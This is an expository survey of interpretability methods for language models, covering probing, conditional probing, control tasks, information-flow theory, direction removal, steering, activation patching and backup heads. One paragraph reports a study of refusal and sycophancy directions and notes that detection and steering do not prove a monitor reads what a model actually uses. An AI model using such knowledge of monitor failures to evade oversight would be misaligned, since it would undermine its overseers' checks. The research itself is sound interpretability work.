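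Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on amounts of data ranging from a single example to a language's whole annotated corpus, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. With few examples, BERT and two similar models provided negative information about the grammatical relations between English words, because the probes overfitted the models' long vectors, while fastText still provided positive information. The study also tested giving each word a fixed random vector. As the training data grew, these vectors came close to fastText on parts of speech, most clearly in English. A random vector only identifies its word, so the probes must have learned the words' parts of speech from the labelled examples.

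### What the activation adds to the input

One way to allow for this is to subtract the score of a baseline B, such as the input embedding, which is a token's vector at layer 0, before any layer has processed it. Hewitt and colleagues show that subtraction can hide what the later layer contributes.

Suppose the sixteen countries are divided into four regions of four countries each. B identifies the country's region, and H identifies the country's place in its region's list but not the region. Each carries 2 bits about the country, so subtracting one score from the other gives zero. But someone who already knows B learns 2 more bits from H.

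Conditional probing measures those 2 bits. The researcher trains one probe on B and H together, and another on B with zeros in place of H. The difference in their losses estimates

I_F(H→V|B) = S_F(V|B) − S_F(V|B,H).

Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word embeddings. With simple subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits about coarse parts of speech beyond the embedding, and the second provided 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halved the apparent decline. In RoBERTa, a model with twelve layers, subtraction suggested that later layers lose information about parts of speech. Conditional probing showed that they mostly lose what the word alone would reveal, while the information that depends on context persists much deeper into the network. For names and sentence sentiment, the two methods showed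 the same trends.

In the landmark task, the sensible baseline is the embeddings of the ruin's name. The embedding of the prompt's last word, "is", can't help a probe at that position find the country, because it is the same in every prompt. But if the training set contains every ruin, a probe may learn each ruin's country from its name, and the conditional information will be close to zero even if the model does work out the country.

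### When the probe supplies the answer

A model could map ruins directly to capitals. Its activation at "is" would then hold the identity of the ruin but no separate representation of the country. If a researcher trains a probe on thousands of prompts about 200 ruins, each labelled with its country, the probe can learn which country goes with each ruin. The step from ruin to country then happens in the probe rather than in the model.

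A linear probe can still memorise the country of each ruin if every ruin has its own direction in the activation, independent of the others, because the matrix W can then store a country for each one. Measuring mutual information doesn't rule out memorisation either, because an activation that identifies the ruin already carries all 4 bits of information about its country. Testing the probe on ruins that were not in its training set is a more direct check, because memorised pairs don't help with those.

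Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure a probe's capacity to memorise. As Pimentel and colleagues describe them, the researcher gives each word a random label, keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, and trains a probe of the same design to predict it. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. In the landmark task, every ruin would get a random country. Fresh prompts would contain many of the same ruins, so a probe could score well by remembering their assigned countries. If the researcher instead shuffled the labels of individual prompts, no probe could predict the labels of fresh prompts.

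Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to a control task is to look up each word's label and guess the most common label for new words. If 10% of test prompts name a new ruin and the sixteen random labels are equally common, this method labels about 91% of the prompts correctly (1 − 0.1 × 15/16). Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though people also learn much of a language by memory. The tasks are also unnatural because they would require a word such as "love" to be always a noun or always a verb.

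Their objection is strong if the researcher wants to know how much information is present. It is weaker if the researcher wants to know whether the model took the step from Machu Picchu to Peru, because a probe that memorised such pairs would give the same reading whether or not the model took that step.

Voita and Titov (2020) instead take into account how hard it is to train the probe. They measure description length, the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels to someone who has the activations but not the probe. Hewitt and colleagues and Pimentel and Cotterell both discuss this measure. In one version, the sender transmits the labels one at a time, and both sides retrain the probe on the labels sent so far. The number of bits needed for each label is the probe's loss on that label, and the description length is the sum of these losses.

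Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, and probes on two different layers both end with a loss of 0.5 bits per label. The first probe reaches that loss after 100 labels and the second after 800. Before that, each label takes the full 4 bits to encode. The description lengths are 100 × 4 + 900 × 0.5 = 850 bits and 800 × 4 + 200 × 0.5 = 3,300 bits. The final losses are equal, but the second probe had to learn much more from its examples.

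Description length grows without limit as the data set grows, so results from data sets of different sizes cannot be compared directly. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their own measure partly because it converges. Hewitt and colleagues add that a researcher must still choose a class of probes, although Voita and Titov found that the exact choice mattered less.

Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit network before training it and found that its random layers had already cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. The largest improvement came from the first step that replaces negative numbers with zero. So good probe accuracy at a layer is weak evidence that training taught the layer anything about the variable, unless the same probe does worse on a copy of the network with random weights.

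### Simple probes and powerful probes

Researchers who favour simple probes want a good score to reflect the representation. A linear probe can do little computation, so if it succeeds, the model must already have done most of it. Hewitt and Liang found that a neural network probe often labelled words ending in -s as plural proper nouns, which suggested to them that it was less faithful than a linear probe to what the model had learned.

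Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall, and that a weak probe can miss information that is present. They add that complexity is hard to define. A network with one large enough hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded range of inputs, so the number of layers does not determine how powerful a probe is. But they grant that a simple probe can show whether the information is in a form that later parts of the system could easily use.

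A year later, Pimentel took a different position, writing with Cotterell that researchers learn nothing meaningful about a representation from a sufficiently complex probe trained on unlimited data. They also wrote that restricting probes to linear ones "seems arbitrary", and proposed limiting the data instead. Hewitt and colleagues treat the class of probes as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the variable, and say researchers should choose that class for reasons outside the experiment.

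The right class of probe depends on the claim. The strongest available probe is best for setting a minimum on the information in an activation. A probe meant to show that the model's next layers could use the country should be limited to roughly what those layers can compute. Linear probes are a reasonable first approximation, because attention and the MLP both begin by applying linear maps to a rescaled residual stream. But the operations after those maps are nonlinear, so the next layers may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

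In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026), Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi show how to report results when the choice of probe matters. They measured how much of each layer's own input they could reconstruct from its output in image classifiers. Their main probe was linear, with weights they calculated exactly, so no training choice could affect the result. They then added nonlinear parts of increasing width, starting from the linear solution. As a control, they trained the same probes to reconstruct shuffled inputs.

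Before running this comparison, Spiridonov and colleagues set two standards. Widening the probe from 4 to 16 times the layer's width should change the share of variance it recovered by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases, and the score on shuffled inputs should stay below 0.1 in at least 90%. Of the 60 cases, only 63% met the first standard and 58% met the second. Most failures of the first standard occurred in layers with too few outputs to preserve their input, so the researchers describe their values for those layers as minimums.

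Comparisons between networks were more stable. The researchers subtracted the score of a layer with random weights from that of the trained layer, and in 18 of 20 layers the difference had the same sign with the linear probe as with the widest one. The median change in the difference was 0.010, so they do not interpret effects smaller than about that. Training appeared to reduce recoverability on average in ten networks, but in three of them the effect fell below this threshold. These were image networks, but the same check would also suit a language model and would show whether a ranking of layers stays the same when the probe changes.

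### Variables that go together

A probe can also score well by reading a different variable that accompanies V in its training set. In prompts about capitals, for example, Peru always goes with Lima. An upper layer might hold Lima but no longer Peru, and a probe trained to return Peru would still succeed. More prompts about capitals would not reveal this, but the researcher could test whether the same probe returns the right country on questions about currencies, where Peru goes with the sol.

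When two variables are imperfectly correlated, the danger of a probe reading the wrong one depends on how strong the correlation is. If two yes-or-no variables are each true half the time, a correlation of 0.9 means they agree on 95% of examples. A probe for V that reads the other variable instead would be right 95% of the time, and its reading would carry 0.71 bits of information about V. On inputs where the two variables are independent, it would be right half the time and carry no information about V.

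In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much correlation between concepts in the training data real probes can have before they become less accurate. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 training sentences, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings," with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then chose training examples to set the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, at different levels between 0 and 1. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlation. They trained linear probes on the middle layers of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how closely each probe's score followed the true label on the test set.

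The scores stayed fairly constant up to a training correlation of 0.5 and then began to fall. In theory, two examples in which the concepts do not go together are enough to separate them, so the fall reflects what the probes learned in practice. Probes for each concept predicted it almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others, so the fall was not due to the models merging the concepts. The threshold comes from four simple concepts in artificial sentences and may not hold elsewhere, but natural text has many correlations that nobody has measured. Mueller and colleagues advise researchers to look for variables that might correlate with the one they are studying.

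If the inputs change, a reading can become worse than useless to someone who trusts its probabilities. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) defines both average and pointwise usable information. The pointwise version compares the probability given to V's true value with and without the input, and it is negative when ignoring the input would have given a better prediction. Suppose a probe has learned to put 95% on whichever value its confound indicates. Each correct reading gives log₂(0.95/0.5) = 0.93 bits, and each wrong one gives log₂(0.05/0.5) = −3.32 bits. If the confound and V become independent, half the readings are wrong and the average is about −1.2 bits.

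The form of a task can be a confound in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on two-hop and one-hop questions to detect whether a model has worked out an intermediate answer. The two-hop questions are longer and more often contain phrases such as "the country where", so the probe may detect the wording instead. Kramár and colleagues' probes failed on long prompts after training on short ones, which shows that length alone can matter. To separate wording from computation, the researcher could test the probe on one-hop questions padded to the same length and on two-hop questions with new phrasing. If the probe's reading changes with the phrasing, its accuracy on the original questions is no evidence that the model worked out an intermediate answer.

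## Information that is split between parts of the network

Negative probe results can be as misleading as positive ones. A researcher may probe every component of a layer separately, find no trace of a variable, and then read it easily from a later layer.

This example again uses prompts about Machu Picchu or the Great Pyramid, in English or French, with all four combinations equally common. M is 1 if the site is in Africa, and Z is 1 if the prompt is in French. Each layer's attention consists of several heads working in parallel. One head outputs Z, and another outputs M ⊕ Z, the exclusive or (XOR) of M and Z, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

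| Prompt | M | Z | M ⊕ Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machu Picchu, English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machu Picchu, French | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Great Pyramid, English | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Great Pyramid, French | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The head with M ⊕ Z carries 0 bits about M, because M is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value M ⊕ Z takes. The head with Z also carries 0 bits. Together they carry the full bit, because M is 1 exactly when their outputs differ. If a later component compares the two outputs, a probe there will read M perfectly, and the information will seem to first appear there. The data processing inequality still holds, because the two heads together already carried the bit.

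*Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2020) points out that cryptography uses this method to hide messages from eavesdroppers, and communication networks use it to save capacity. In the paper's butterfly network example, two receivers each need two bits, M₁ and M₂. One gets M₁ over a side link and the other gets M₂. A middle link that can carry only one bit sends M₁ ⊕ M₂ to both, and each receiver can then work out the missing bit.

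### Redundancy and synergy

Partial information decomposition splits what two components, X₁ and X₂, tell us about M into four parts. As *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) defines them, each component may have unique information, both may share redundant information, and synergistic information appears only when both are present:

I(M;X₁,X₂) = Uni₁ + Uni₂ + Red + Syn.

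What a component carries on its own includes the redundant part, and what it adds to the other component includes the synergistic part:

I(M;X₁) = Uni₁ + Red and I(M;X₁|X₂) = Uni₁ + Syn.

In the XOR example, Syn is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. If each head instead carried a copy of M, Red would be 1 bit and the other parts would be zero.

Measuring the components separately and together gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy:

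I(M;X₁) + I(M;X₂) − I(M;X₁,X₂) = Red − Syn.

For example, let M consist of two independent fair bits, M₁ and M₂. If X₁ is M₁ and X₂ is M₂, each component has 1 unique bit. If instead both components carry M₁, and X₁ also carries Z while X₂ also carries M₂ ⊕ Z, there is 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit. In both arrangements each component carries 1 bit about M and the pair carries 2, but removing X₁ loses M₁ in the first and M₂ in the second. Distinguishing them requires also defining one of the four parts, and Venkatesh and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a definition.

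### A definition that leaves no gaps

Venkatesh and colleagues wanted a definition of information flow under which a message always follows an unbroken path. They model a computing system as a graph. At each time step, every node computes a function of the values it receives, possibly with its own randomness, and sends the results along edges to nodes at the next step. An edge from a node to itself at the next step represents memory. The message, M, is a variable chosen by the experimenter that enters only at the start. In a language model, the steps could be layers and the nodes could be token positions, with the residual stream as memory and attention as the remaining edges.

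Their main requirement is that information about M cannot vanish and then reappear. If no edge carries any at one step, no edge may carry any later. Three plausible rules for deciding whether an edge carries M break this requirement:

| An edge carries M if its value gives information about M | Edge values for which no edge qualifies |
|---|---|
| on its own | Z and M ⊕ Z |
| on its own, or to someone who knows one other edge | Z₁, Z₂ and M ⊕ Z₁ ⊕ Z₂ |
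| on its own, or to someone who knows all other edges | Z twice and M ⊕ Z twice |

In every row, the edges together determine M, so a node at the next step can recover it. When two independent random bits hide M, knowing one other edge is not enough to detect what an edge contributes to information about M. Knowing all the other edges also fails to detect this when every value has a duplicate, because the duplicate already supplies whatever the edge could add.

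The final definition allows any selection. An edge E carries information about M if, for at least one set S of other edges at the same step,

I(M; X(E) | X(S)) > 0,

where X(E) is the value on the edge and S may be empty. With the duplicated values, an edge carrying M ⊕ Z qualifies if S contains one copy of Z and leaves out the other copy of M ⊕ Z.

To see that this definition meets the requirement, number the edges at one step from 1 to n. The chain rule gives

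I(M;X₁,…,Xₙ) = I(M;X₁) + I(M;X₂|X₁) + … + I(M;Xₙ|X₁,…,Xₙ₋₁).

If no edge carries M, every term on the right is zero, so the values at that step together hold no information about M. The values at the next step depend only on these values and on randomness unrelated to M, so by the data processing inequality they hold no information about M either. The same is true of every later step.

### The information-path theorem

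An input node is one whose outgoing values depend on M at the start. Venkatesh and colleagues then prove that if the values leaving a node depend on M, there is at least one path to that node from an input node on which every edge carries information about M.

The proof is by contradiction. If no such path existed, the nodes could be split into two groups, with every node that the input nodes can reach along M-carrying edges in the first and all other nodes, including the output node, in the second. No edge from the first group to the second would carry M, even in combination with other edges at its step. The earliest nodes in the second group would therefore send out values unrelated to M. The same would be true of each later node in the second group, because its inputs come only from the first group or from earlier nodes in the second. The output node's values would then not depend on M,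 which contradicts the starting assumption that they do.

The argument has to divide the whole graph because it would fail at single nodes. The head that outputs Z counts as carrying M, although it only detects the language of the prompt and has received no information about the site. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an orphan. They accept this result because swapping Z and M ⊕ Z would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so any measure based only on observation must treat them alike.

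The theorem assumes that M enters only at the start, and that each node's randomness is independent of M and of the randomness at other nodes. In a trained network the variation comes from the inputs, and the tokens of a prompt do not vary independently ("Machu" nearly always comes before "Picchu"). A researcher could satisfy the independence assumption by treating the whole prompt as one input node that sends each position its token.

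To find the path, the researcher must also observe every edge, including memory, without noise. If one edge is missing, information about M can disappear from the recordings and return later. The researcher can partly check for this. If the recorded values at one step give information about M that those at the previous step do not, something unrecorded must have supplied it. But passing the check doesn't rule out a missing edge, because an unrecorded value may duplicate a recorded one.

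Even with complete recordings, an edge on the path may have no influence on the output. If a node receives M from two other nodes and uses only one copy, both edges carry M, but the edge carrying the unused copy doesn't affect the output.

### The number of sets and the number of prompts

A fully connected graph of N nodes has N² edges at each step, and so 2^(N²) sets of edges. Venkatesh and colleagues consider searching these sets prohibitive beyond about five or six fully connected nodes, although graphs with few connections are easier to search. In a layer with 32 attention heads, each head has 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, sets of other heads to condition on.

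With 12 heads there are only 2,048 sets per head, but testing each set with a 5% false alarm rate would give about 102 false alarms, on average, for a head that carries no information about M. A single false alarm is enough for the head to count as carrying M. Dividing the 5% by 2,048 removes most of these errors, but the tests may then miss weak flows that are real.

Conditioning on a large set of heads also requires a lot of data. Even if each head carried only one bit, conditioning on 11 heads would divide 10,000 prompts among 2,048 combinations, or about five prompts per combination.

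Venkatesh and colleagues suggest measuring the flow on an edge E by the largest value of I(M; X(E) | X(S)) over all sets S. In the XOR example this gives 1 bit for each head, or 2 bits in total, although the variable has only 1. The amounts on different edges therefore can't be added to get the total information about the variable.

### Flow and the effect of cutting an edge

*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) compares this measure with the effects of changing the network. It begins with two cases in which the measure does not predict these effects. In the first, a neuron carries a great deal of information about M, but removing it has no effect because all its outgoing weights are zero. In the second, a neuron carries no information about M but acts as a gate that determines whether that information is passed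 on. In a language model, a head that detects whether the prompt asks for a capital or for a building's age could be such a gate. It would hold no information about the country, but removing it could change whether the country affects the answer.

To see how often flow is a good guide in practice, the researchers trained small classifiers and followed two messages through them, the correct label and a protected attribute, such as sex when the task was predicting income. They estimated each neuron's flow from the accuracy of classifiers trained on its activation, both alone and combined with other neurons' activations. They multiplied this by the size of each outgoing weight to get the flow on that edge. They then cut each edge in turn and measured the change in the output's accuracy or in its bias, meaning how well the output predicted the protected attribute.

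The correlations below are negative where cutting an edge with more flow caused a larger drop:

| Network | Message | Correlation in each layer, from earliest to last |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 1 hidden layer | Label | −0.35, −0.20 |
| | Attribute | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Income data, 1 hidden layer | Label | −0.77, −0.11 |
| | Attribute | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Income data, 2 hidden layers | Label | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 |
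| | Attribute | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits, 5 hidden layers | Label | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 |
| | Attribute | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

Flow was a useful guide in the early layers of the smallest networks and almost useless in the digit network. The researchers think flow did poorly in the last layer because two output neurons encode the same yes-or-no answer, so cutting an edge to one leaves the other intact. In the digit network, cutting any single edge had little effect, and the researchers used a faster, cruder estimate of flow, which may have weakened the correlations further.

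Some of the correlation could come from the weights alone, since cutting a large weight tends to do more damage whatever information it carries. Another experiment suggests that the information matters too. On the artificial data, the researchers gradually weakened the parts with the most attribute flow relative to label flow. Bias fell by almost 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 2. When they ranked the parts by the reverse ratio, using the weights in the same way, bias rose.

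These networks had at most six neurons in a hidden layer. For language models, the closest evidence concerns combinations of attention heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's error when some components keep their true values and the rest take values from other inputs. If the answer is the XOR of three fair bits, the average squared error is ½ when none, one or two of the bits keep their true values, and 0 when all three do. Restoring only one or two components at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters.

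Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to heads in GPT-2, on a task where the model must choose which of two named people receives something. The method separated redundant heads, which can substitute for each other, from pairs that work synergistically. With ten components, they could test all 1,024 combinations, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component.

Other studies measure synergy in the overall activity of heads. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) recorded heads on six categories of task and found the most synergistic interactions in the middle layers. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), removing synergistic heads harms performance on complex tasks disproportionately compared with removing redundant ones, but such results cover only pairs because decomposing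 the information in all the units at once is intractable. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used an approximation and found that groups of three heads were redundant in the first layers of three models, including GPT-2 and BERT. These studies make it plausible that a language model splits information between heads, but they don't show that it splits information about a chosen variable such as the country, because none of them measures that.

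### Probes on one head, neuron or position

A variable can be hard to find in single components even when it is not an exact XOR of them. Suppose M is 1 or −1 and Z is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1. One neuron holds M + 10Z and another holds 10Z. The first carries less than 0.01 bits about M and the second carries none, but subtracting the second from the first gives M exactly. A linear probe on both neurons would read M perfectly, and the model's next layer could do the same subtraction. A linear probe on both components fails if the variable is their XOR.

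If a country probe performs at chance on one head, neuron or token position, the information may therefore be somewhere else, spread over several places, or in a form that the probe cannot read. Probing groups of components is a better test than probing each one alone. Conditional probing, which measures what a component adds to a baseline, can also detect a split, but the choice of baseline matters for the same reasons that the simpler rules for edges failed. A baseline of one other head misses a variable split three ways, and a baseline of all the other heads misses any information that one of them duplicates.

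Probes can fail on a layer that has information about the country, and a successful probe at a later layer can show that the information was there. If a probe at layer 20 reads 3.5 bits about the country, layer 10 as a whole must have held at least 3.5 bits on the same prompts, even if every probe on a single head or position there was at chance. However, those bits may come from the name of the ruin alone.

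## Whether the output depends on what the probe reads

Networks can carry information they don't need for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probe accuracy was within 2 points of that for networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

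Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again whether or not the training sentences varied in tense. In another test, the networks had to compare the first letters of two strings. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, and a probe detected it well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information. Current language models are far larger than these networks from 2020, so they have more room for information that their task doesn't require.

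### Predicting the output without causing it

A probe reading may even predict the model's answer and still not mark its cause. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, each of which is 1 if the country is in Africa and 0 if it isn't. The upper layers use only the first number to choose the capital, and a probe reads only the second. Half of the prompts concern Africa. Then

p(African capital | second number = 1) = 1, but

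p(African capital | do(second number := 1)) = ½.

In the first line, the researcher selects prompts on which the second number is 1, and on those prompts the first number is also 1. In the second line, she sets the second number to 1 on every prompt, and the answer still follows the first number. Changing what the probe reads therefore doesn't change the output, even though the reading and the output share a full bit of information.

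Joshi and colleagues use "estimand" for the quantity that would answer a researcher's question if she could compute it exactly. Comparing readings with answers estimates the first of these probabilities, and adding more prompts doesn't make it an estimate of the second. In a pilot count of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half were worded so that readers could take them as stronger than the method supports. They blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings, since verbs such as "encodes" have both a causal and a looser meaning.

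A researcher can estimate the second probability by intervening on the direction that the probe reads. They can remove the direction, add more of it, or replace the value along it with the value from another prompt.

### Removing the direction

Let ŵ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Projecting it out of the activation gives

h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ.

The probe's score is now the same for every prompt. The researcher runs the rest of the network on h′ and counts how often the answer changes.

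If answers change, the model needed something along that direction, at that layer and on those prompts, but that something may not have been the country. If no answers change, the model didn't need that direction there. It may still have used the country, because the activation may hold another copy along a direction the probe ignored.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed such copies as well. It trained a linear probe, projected out the probe's directions, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. The method was applied to BERT's final layer. With each word visible in the input, BERT identified the word correctly 94% of the time. The table shows this accuracy after removing six grammatical properties, and after removing the same number of directions chosen at random.

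| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | BERT's word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
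| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the null result applies only from the final layer onward. The result also depends on the task. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing the same information lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points.

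The top row shows a problem with the method. To erase grammatical relations, the method removed 738 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions. Nearly any network would fail after that, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the first three tests with methods that remove fewer directions. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use and needs about one direction per label. Erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by 85 points with repeated projection but only 7 with LEACE. For the 45 parts of speech, the drop was 80 points with repeated projection and 23 with LEACE. Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by less than half a point in the LEACE tests. With repeated projection, removing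 random directions lowered performance more than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties.

BERT therefore depended on these properties, though much less than the original figures suggest. By the newer measure, the 45 parts of speech mattered about three times as much as grammatical relations, which had originally appeared to matter most.

A trustworthy removal must be complete, leaving no usable trace of the variable, and selective, leaving other information alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores both from 0 to 1 and combines them in their harmonic mean:

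reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is zero because it is not complete at all.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures selectivity with a separate probe for a variable that should stay the same. Suppose a researcher removes the country, and a probe for the prompt's language shifts from 80% English and 20% French to 50% each. That is a shift of 0.3, and the largest possible shift, to 100% French, is 0.8. Selectivity is therefore 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625. If completeness is 0.95, reliability is 0.75. These scores cover only the variables that have trained probes, so damage to anything else goes undetected.

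As another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct labels of the erased property and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can explain the drop in accuracy. However, the labels might also help the network make up for other information the removal destroyed.

Even LEACE removes only what linear probes can use. If a later layer extracts the country by a nonlinear step, such as comparing two numbers, the model can still use the country after LEACE appears to have removed it.

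### Adding the direction

To test whether a direction is sufficient to change the output, a researcher adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + αŵ.

This is steering, and α sets its strength. If a push towards Egypt changes the answer from Lima to Cairo, the direction can influence the answer. That doesn't show that it normally does, and the size of the push matters. Suppose the score ŵ·h is usually near 2 for African countries and −2 for others. A push of 4 gives a Peruvian prompt a score typical of African prompts, but a push of 40 gives it a score that no prompt reaches, and the upper layers may then behave in ways they never do in ordinary use.

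Joshi and colleagues conclude that successfully steering a model along a direction shows a way to control its behaviour, but does not show that the model has an internal variable for the concept. The direction may combine several concepts, and other directions may work equally well.

If pushing the activation along the probe's direction doesn't change the output, that result is informative only if the push substantially changed the probe's reading. For example, if the reading moves all the way from Peru to Egypt and the model still answers "Lima", the model isn't relying on that direction alone.

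In a 2026 forum post, a researcher compared detection, steering and removal for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. Steering worked in every comparison, but removal sometimes failed. In Gemma-2, removing the direction between the two classes' average activations raised refusal by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it. The researcher attributed this to other differences between the prompts, such as formality or length. When the researcher corrected the direction for the main variation within each class, removing it cut refusal by 17 points.

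In 17 of 22 cases, the researcher found a direction that passed the removal test, and found none in the other 5. The post proposes a rule for predicting which direction will work, but its author set the threshold on these same cases, and nobody has tested the rule on others. The failures show why a monitor's developers shouldn't treat detection and steering together as proof that a model uses what the monitor reads.

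### Patching in another activation

Patching replaces an activation with one the model really computed on another prompt. Let h_b be the activation for Machu Picchu and h_s the activation for the Great Pyramid, with Δ = h_s − h_b. A researcher can patch the whole vector, or only its component along a direction d of length 1:

whole vector: h′ = h_s

one direction: h′ = h_b + (d·Δ)d.

The usual measure is the change in the log odds of Cairo over Lima. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if two prompts have the same length, patching every position of a layer must have the same effect as changing the prompt. Such a patch always succeeds, so it gives no information about the country. Patching a single position is more informative. When two film reviews differed in two words, patching either word at an early layer moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole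 layer.

If patching the vector at "is" changes the answer to "Cairo", the cause could be the ruin's identity rather than the country, because the patch transfers both. Separating them requires interchange interventions on a chosen part of the activation. If the answer stays "Lima", the difference between the two vectors was too weak to change it while every other position still came from the Machu Picchu prompt.

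Patching only the probe's direction looks more precise, and it can have a larger effect than patching the whole vector. Let g be the gradient of the log odds, meaning how much they change per unit of change in each number of the activation. For small changes, the effect of the whole patch is

g·Δ = (g·d)(d·Δ) + the effect of everything else in Δ.

If g = (1, 1) and Δ = (3, −2), the whole patch has an effect of 1. Patching only the first number has an effect of 3, and patching only the second has an effect of −2. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a similar ratio in a small Qwen model, where a direction trained to change the answer moved it three times as far as the whole final activation did. A patch may have a larger effect only because it leaves out parts of the activation that have the opposite effect, so a larger effect is not better evidence that a direction carries the variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz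 recommend always reporting the effect of the whole patch as a reference.

A patch can also switch on a pathway that the model wasn't using, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows. Suppose an activation varies between prompts along one direction, v₁, which the next layer ignores. The next layer does respond to another direction, v₂, but the activation hardly varies along it. Patching along either direction alone does nothing. Patching along their combination,

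v = (v₁ + v₂)/√2,

has an effect. If the two prompts differ by 4 along v₁, they differ by 4/√2 along v. The patch moves the activation by that amount along v, which shifts it by 2 along v₁ and by 2 along v₂. The next layer now receives a change along v₂ that no ordinary prompt would cause. A probe could read the variable from v because v contains v₁, and the patch would appear to confirm that the model uses it. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether one published case was an illusion of this kind. A removal test would help here. Projecting out v₁, or v₂ around its average value, would leave the output nearly unchanged.

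Patching and probing can identify different parts of a network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the positions showing objects, but patching those positions didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. The middle-layer positions may have passed on pieces of information that the network later combined into a count.

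*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the whole activation of Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, did equally well at every layer. Its scores therefore did not indicate that interventions would have their largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to the single direction used in the interventions scored 100% at layer 5, but it also did well across layers 0 to 15, so it narrowed the range of layers without singling out layer 5.

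### Backup components

Removing something the model uses does not always change the output. Suppose two attention heads each supply "Peru", and the probability of "Lima" is 1/(1 + e^(2−4s)), where s is the number of heads supplying "Peru". With both heads, the probability is 0.998. Removing either one lowers it only to 0.881, but removing both lowers it to 0.119. A researcher who tested one head at a time might dismiss both as unimportant.

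Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination, after the philosophical problem of two people who throw rocks at a bottle at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where several causes usually add up and each has a measurable effect.

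In a related case, preemption, a backup has little effect until the main component fails. GPT-2 small has three main heads that copy the right name in sentences about two people, and eight known backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the other 141 heads, including the backups, by the effect of removing each one. This ranking separated the backups from the rest with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew after the main three were removed gave a score of 0.94.

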